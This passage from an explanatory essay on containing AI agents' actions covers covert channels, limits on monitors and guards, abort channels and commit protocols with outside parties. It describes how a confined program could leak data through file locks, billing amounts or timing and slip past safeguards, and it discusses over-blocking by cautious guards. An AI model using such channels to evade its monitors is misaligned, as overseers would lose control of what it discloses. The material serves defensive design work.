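4. Committing or aborting reveals nothing to people who should not know.
5. Outside parties will join the transaction when their part has to succeed or fail with the rest.

Designers state some of these premises. Mohammadi and colleagues assume that wrappers intercept every tool call that has an effect, and that developers have labelled those effects correctly. Their guarantees do not cover calls that bypass the wrappers.

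### Covert channels

The difficulty of intercepting everything is older than the internet. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to its owner. He called this the confinement problem and sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels use something that one program can write and another can read, such as a temporary file.
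- Legitimate channels carry information that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for the service.
- Covert channels use something never intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer.

One of his storage channels needs only permission to read. Suppose the system blocks writes to any file that another program has open for reading. The confined program opens a file to signal 1 and leaves it closed to signal 0. The owner's program then tries to write to the file, and receives a 1 if the write is blocked and a 0 if it succeeds. The confined program can send a whole document this way without writing anything, using two more files to signal when each bit is ready and when it has arrived.

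Lampson's remedy for this channel resembles copy-on-write. If someone tries to write to the file, the system gives the confined program a private copy to read and lets the writer proceed, so the writer notices nothing. A staging layer that gives each agent its own view of the files could close the same channel.

The bill and the computer's speed are harder to control, because rolling back files does not change how much work a program did. Suppose a provider bills an agent's tasks to the cent, with charges from $1.00 to $11.23. There are 1,024 possible bills, so each can carry up to 10 bits of information. Rounding to the nearest dollar leaves 11 possible bills and reduces the limit to about 3.5 bits.

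Lampson proposed closing such channels completely by letting the customer determine everything the program puts into them. The system would enforce those choices, if necessary by slowing the program down. For example, if an agent's tasks take between 5 and 60 minutes, the runtime could deliver every result after exactly an hour. This hides how long the work took but makes a five-minute task take twelve times as long. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how much a covert channel can carry and accept the remaining leakage.

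He considered total isolation, in which a program calls no other program, "quite impractical". He also doubted that anyone could find every channel rigorously, even in a moderately complex system. Chen and colleagues, who built Cordon, give a formal reason why an unnoticed channel matters. Let H be the history of a run and π(H) the part of it that a safeguard can observe. If H is harmful, H′ is harmless, and

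π(H) = π(H′)

then the safeguard cannot reliably tell which one it is looking at. Two runs may produce the same files and messages while one also signals a secret through its timing. A runtime that ignores timing would treat them alike.

A defender of transactions can reply that Lampson's program is designed to leak, while a merely careless agent is unlikely to encode a client's name in its processor use. That is a good reason to deal with ordinary channels first, but an agent under an attacker's control might use a covert channel, and even a slow one can carry a password.

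Designers can also overlook ordinary channels. The AI Village e-mails, for example, went out through a web page rather than a mail tool. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a misconfiguration had given internet access to test environments described as offline. A designer can therefore claim to intercept every known channel of a particular system only if someone also tests whether the system is set up as described.

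### Predicting what a program will do

If a tool only sends e-mail, a developer can label it once and the label will hold for every call. A shell command is harder to classify because it can run any program, including one the agent has just written. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever perform a forbidden action such as uploading a file.

The proof begins with a simpler question, whether a program will ever finish. Suppose a checker could always answer it correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and stops if the checker predicts that it won't. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

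For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P in isolation and then uploads a file. The new program uploads the file if and only if P finishes. A checker that could always predict uploads could therefore predict whether P finishes, and no checker can do that for every program.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had settled when he wrote. Running it for a million steps would prove a violation if the safe opened, but could not prove the program harmless, because the safe might still open at the next step.

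Confidentiality is harder still. Pérez-Acle counts a program as confidential if it publishes the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. Outputs that match so far may differ later, and if only one of the two runs has published a line, the other may just be slow. Observation therefore cannot always confirm a leak of this kind, let alone rule one out.

A time limit makes these questions answerable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must, for some programs, take about as long as running the program for the whole period. Staging checks file changes this way, by running the command in a private layer and inspecting what it did.

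A runtime can also avoid having to predict a program's actions by intercepting each one just before it happens. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, compare a guard, which judges a program's text in advance, with a monitor, which can stop each action as the program attempts it. The monitor's policy is a set of forbidden sequences of actions. They prove that an error-free monitor exists exactly when a computer can always decide whether a given sequence is in that set. This is easy to decide for a rule such as "never contact this address", however complicated the program is.

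*The Two Boundaries* (2026) claims that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a policy. This is true of a monitor that has to predict the action, but one that waits for the program to attempt it needs to check only that action and the ones before it.

Interception doesn't solve the problem of disclosure, however. A request from the law firm's agent can reveal that a client is insolvent if the agent would not have sent it for a solvent client, and a monitor observes only the request the agent made. The runtime could run the agent again with an invented file and compare the requests, but a match in one test would not prove that they always match.

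### What over-blocking costs

A runtime can be safe without classifying every action correctly if it holds or refuses every action that it cannot show to be harmless. The impossibility result does not apply to this conservative policy because the policy does not have to let every harmless action through. Pérez-Acle recommends something similar, a checkable list that includes every program the operator must allow and excludes every program it must refuse. The list may include or exclude any other program.

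Blocking every forbidden output can also stop harmless work. Amer and colleagues prove that a guard that blocks all forbidden outputs must also block infinitely many permitted ones if no computer can decide the policy exactly and the model can produce any text. This does not establish how often permitted outputs would be blocked in practice, and they state that their result sets no minimum on the average error rate. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases came mainly from programs built to defeat the checker. Agents do not write random programs, however, so the simulations give only a rough idea of how rare such cases would be in agents' work.

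Restrictions on confidential data already interrupt agents' work, since Flowsh's cautious labels let only 22.2% of mixed-data runs finish without approvals. Over-blocking can also cause harm directly. Amer and colleagues warn that it may suppress information people need to recognise a danger. For instance, an agent that finds a serious fault in confidential factory logs may be unable to alert the engineer who could fix it.

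Wrong labels are probably a more common problem than undecidable programs. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled an irreversible e-mail action, 300 of 500 messages that should have stayed in the queue went out. In a separate test, a wrong label released 17 of 200 irreversible actions. The rates depend on the test setup, but in both tests one false label caused the failure of a mechanism that had stopped every correctly labelled message. Holding all unlabelled actions by default would prevent leaks from missing labels, but it would not catch an action wrongly marked as safe.

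### When one step needs the answer to another

Even a perfect classifier cannot make an outside party answer a question it has not received. Let a₁ be a question that the agent sends, r₁ the reply, and a₂ the action that the agent chooses because of the reply. The events have to happen in this order:

release a₁ → receive r₁ → choose a₂ → check a₁ and a₂ together

But a transaction that holds everything until the final check requires

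check a₁ and a₂ together → release a₁

The runtime cannot hold a question until after the check if the agent needs the reply before the check. It has to release the question before the check, give the agent a substitute for the reply, or stop the task.

Crash-recovery methods can let a program send output early. The input logs that Elnozahy and colleagues describe keep a restarted program consistent with what it has already sent, if the system can record every unpredictable event. For an agent, those events would include the model's own outputs. But even a perfect log does not help if the agent should never have sent the message.

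The runtime can check the question in isolation before releasing it, which is enough when the rule concerns only what has happened so far, such as a ban on naming the client. But some steps are acceptable only if a later one follows. Reserving the last room in a hotel may be reasonable if the agent then books the flight, but is a nuisance to other guests if it doesn't. A check at the time of the reservation cannot establish whether the agent will book the flight.

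Simulation removes the dependency on an outside party only when a stored copy gives the same answer that party would, or when the agent needs only an acknowledgement.

The agent can also plan for every possible answer. Suppose it needs to ask its preferred supplier whether a spare part is in stock. It prepares an order to that supplier in case the answer is yes and an order to a second supplier in case the answer is no. A reviewer can approve the question and both orders before the agent sends anything. The preferred supplier still learns that someone wants the part, but the reviewer has accepted that in advance.

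This works for a few questions with predictable answers, but as in the van negotiation, there are soon too many combinations to prepare for. It is little use for a research question, because the agent doesn't know what the answer might be.

Guessing the reply does not help in the same way. An agent can assume that the part is in stock, continue working, and compare its guess with the real reply later. This saves time when the guess is right, but the runtime still has to send the question, and a wrong guess may mean that the approved plan no longer applies.

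Atomix makes its reservations before the final check, so the agent works with real confirmations. Mohammadi and colleagues accept the resulting disclosure so that Atomix can work with providers that have not changed their software.

### What an abort can reveal

Even if the runtime holds every effect until the end, discarding them may reveal information to someone, because transactions that share data can interfere with each other. *Safe Serializable Secure Scheduling* (Sheff, Magrino and colleagues, 2016) calls the resulting leaks abort channels.

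In their example, a hospital employee called Patsy is allowed to see which patients have HIV. Her program reads each patient's HIV status and, only if it is positive, the patient's address. Her colleague Mallory is allowed to see and update addresses but not to see HIV status. Mallory updates every patient's address while Patsy's program is running. If an update collides with the program's read of the same address, the database may abort Mallory's transaction. From the abort, Mallory can infer that Patsy's program needed the address and therefore that the patient has HIV.

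Sheff and colleagues built this attack and made collisions more likely by having Patsy check the same HIV-positive patient about once a second, simulating a network delay of a tenth of a second, and carefully tuning the timing. Over 90 minutes, Mallory received an abort about once for every 20 transactions Patsy attempted, or roughly every 20 seconds. The experiment shows that the channel exists, but an attacker in a real hospital might learn much less.

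The fix was to have Patsy's program read every patient's address before looking at the HIV status, so Mallory's chance of an abort no longer depended on the secret. Like a decoy search, this hides the informative read among uninformative ones, and it requires more reads.

An agent that works alone in a private folder has no abort channel of this kind, because nobody else receives a message when the runtime deletes the folder. The problem arises when agents or people share a database. If a law firm's agent is working on a confidential takeover, a colleague who tries to update the target company's address might get an unexplained abort and guess that someone is interested in the company. Cancelling a hotel reservation also reveals an abort, because the hotel receives the cancellation.

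### Why no protocol can hide every abort

Sheff and colleagues also proved that this problem extends beyond one database. Transactions are serializable if their result matches that of running them one after another in some order. No secure protocol can guarantee this for every set of transactions, even if each transaction is secure by itself.

The counterexample involves two competing cloud companies, run by Alice and Bob, and two customers, Carol and Dave. Each customer wants to stop a job at Alice's company and start one at Bob's as a single transaction. Alice and Bob must not learn about each other's business, and the same goes for Carol and Dave.

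1. Carol's message reaches Alice first, while Dave's reaches Bob first. The other two messages are still on their way.
2. Alice cannot tell whether Dave has started a transaction at all, so she has to be able to complete Carol's without waiting for him. Bob is in the same position with Dave's.
3. Alice therefore puts Carol before Dave, and Bob puts Dave before Carol. No single order matches both records.
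4. To agree on an order, Alice and Bob would have to exchange information about whose message arrived first, which is one of the things they must keep from each other.

The proof assumes that messages can take any length of time to arrive, that any of the transactions can start at any time, and that the protocol cannot add a party whom everyone trusts. It excludes timing leaks, so the conflict exists even without them. Sheff and colleagues note that the proof does not strictly rule out a cryptographic solution, though they knew of none.

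An organisation that owns all the databases can often avoid the problem by appointing a trusted coordinator. Transactions that run entirely on one machine are also safe if it runs them one at a time. Across several machines, a secure order exists when the steps of each transaction form a single sequence and information from each step is allowed to flow to every later step. For example, a transaction can read public data first and secret data afterwards.

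Sheff and colleagues based a protocol called staged commit on a looser version of this last condition. It divides a transaction into stages, and the participants in each stage agree to it before the next begins. Unlike a staging layer, it does not hold effects back. In the hospital example, the first stage settles the order of Patsy's reading of the address and Mallory's update, and Patsy's program reads the HIV status only after that.

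Once a stage has this agreement, a problem in a later stage can no longer cancel it. The earlier participants therefore never receive an abort caused by later secrets, which is how the protocol keeps those secrets from them. But designers of agent runtimes usually want to be able to cancel everything until the final check. That ability conflicts with secrecy when the earlier participants must not learn why, or even whether, a later step failed.

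### Two-phase commit with outside parties

A booking with an airline, a hotel and a car rental company would be easier to contain if all three could promise to complete or cancel it together. Databases do this with two-phase commit, which Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe as follows:

1. One participant finishes its preparations and informs a coordinator, which asks the others to prepare.
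2. Each participant either withdraws or saves everything it needs to complete its part, and reports that it is prepared.
3. If all of them are prepared, the coordinator records the decision to commit and informs them. If one withdraws or takes too long to answer, the coordinator cancels the transaction for everyone.

With N participants, a successful transaction takes 3N − 1 messages, or eight for the three travel companies. More importantly, in the second step each participant gives up its right to withdraw and has to wait for the coordinator's decision, even if it gets a better offer. If the coordinator crashes at that point, all the participants may be stuck until someone repairs it.

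Gray and Lamport solve the crash problem with several coordinators. Their method uses 2F + 1 coordinators to survive F failures, so three can survive the loss of one. But they assume that a failed computer simply stops, rather than falsely reporting that it is prepared or violating a commitment it has made.

The seller of the van in the earlier negotiation would have to make promises that a database can keep and a person usually can't or won't:

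| Promise | A database | The seller of a van |
|---|---|---|
| Be ready to complete the deal | Saves the pending change | Keeps the van for this buyer |
| Not withdraw alone | Waits for the coordinator | Turns down a higher offer from someone else |
| Restore the earlier state after an abort | Discards the change | Forgets what the buyer was willing to pay |

A seller might agree to the first two promises for a deposit. The last is impossible to keep and against the seller's interest. A rival bidder has even less reason to cooperate, and could join transactions and then withdraw to cause delays. An attacker's server could report that it had discarded the data it received while keeping a copy.

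Most outside services do not offer two-phase commit. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary web services and mail servers lack it, and that no runtime can add it from the outside. Suppose an agent has two actions waiting, an e-mail accepting a flat and a payment for the deposit. The final check approves both and the runtime sends the e-mail, but then the bank refuses the payment, leaving the landlord with an acceptance and no deposit. Atomix can retry the payment and record exactly what went out, but it cannot take back the e-mail.

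### Deals between parties who don't trust each other

Strangers can still trade safely if they accept a weaker guarantee. Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira (2019) argue in *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce* that nobody can enforce an all-or-nothing outcome when some parties may cheat. They instead guarantee that anyone who follows the rules ends up no worse off.

In their example, Bob wants to sell two theatre tickets for 100 coins, and Carol is willing to pay 101. Alice arranges the deal and keeps the difference. Bob and Carol place the tickets and the coins in escrow, controlled by programs on two separate blockchains. If everyone accepts the outcome, the programs release the tickets to Carol, 100 coins to Bob and one to Alice. If someone cheats or disappears, the honest parties must not end up worse off, and nobody's property may stay locked up forever.

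Herlihy and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One uses deadlines and needs a known limit on how long messages can take. The other tolerates unpredictable delays but needs a ledger that all parties share.

This works well for property, and an agent could use it to buy something without trusting the seller, but it does not work for information. The blockchains in this model are public, so if the deal collapses, Bob can look up Carol's 101 coins in escrow. The program returns her coins, but Bob still knows what she was prepared to pay and may offer her the next tickets directly. Alice keeps all her coins but no longer has the exclusive knowledge that earned her a commission.

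### Complete relative to a boundary

These objections all concern something outside the runtime's control, and some tasks involve nothing of the kind. Let O be everything that outside parties can observe. Containment is complete relative to a boundary if, whenever the runtime aborts a task,

O(aborted task) = O(no task)

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a copy of a program. The operator has stored the documentation and all the software packages in advance and disconnected the network. The agent edits files in a private layer and runs the tests there. It doesn't need to predict what its commands will do, because all their file changes go to that layer. The test results are real, so no step has to wait for an outside answer. Nobody else uses the folder, and no other company has to agree to anything. If the check fails, the runtime deletes the layer, and no outsider learns of the changes.

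Even here, someone has to decide what lies inside the boundary. If another company hosts the model, it receives the agent's context at every step. Under Lampson's rule, a confined program may call only programs that are confined or that the customer trusts. The operator can therefore run the model locally, or trust the hosting company and count it as inside. The user who reads the results also learns something, and the run takes time and electricity. The equation holds only if outsiders cannot observe these effects, or if the operator has decided that they don't matter.

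Chen and colleagues make only this kind of claim for Cordon, whose guarantees stop at the operations it can intercept and observe. Those guarantees are still useful, because they let an operator discard an agent's mistakes in self-contained work. Nearly half the tool calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, much of which consists of editing and testing files. Analysing a company's stored records or translating a contract can be just as self-contained. The *MuninAI* experiments showed that agents can also do some research from stored documents.

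Others would answer that the most useful tasks are open, because people want agents to find out things they don't yet know and to deal with other people on their behalf. A purchasing agent that never contacts a supplier can't buy anything. Programming also becomes open when the agent needs a new package, looks up an unfamiliar error or deploys the finished software. Programming's share of tool calls doesn't settle the question, because one message that closes a sale may be worth more than a thousand file edits.

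No study cited here measures how much of the value of agents' work comes from closed tasks. The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because an open task often contains long closed stretches. To prepare advice for the firm's insolvent client, the law firm's agent has to search for recent court decisions, and each query needs a check before it is sent. Once the decisions are on the firm's machines, the agent can draft, compare and discard twenty versions inside a transaction. The final letter can wait in the outbox until a lawyer has read it.
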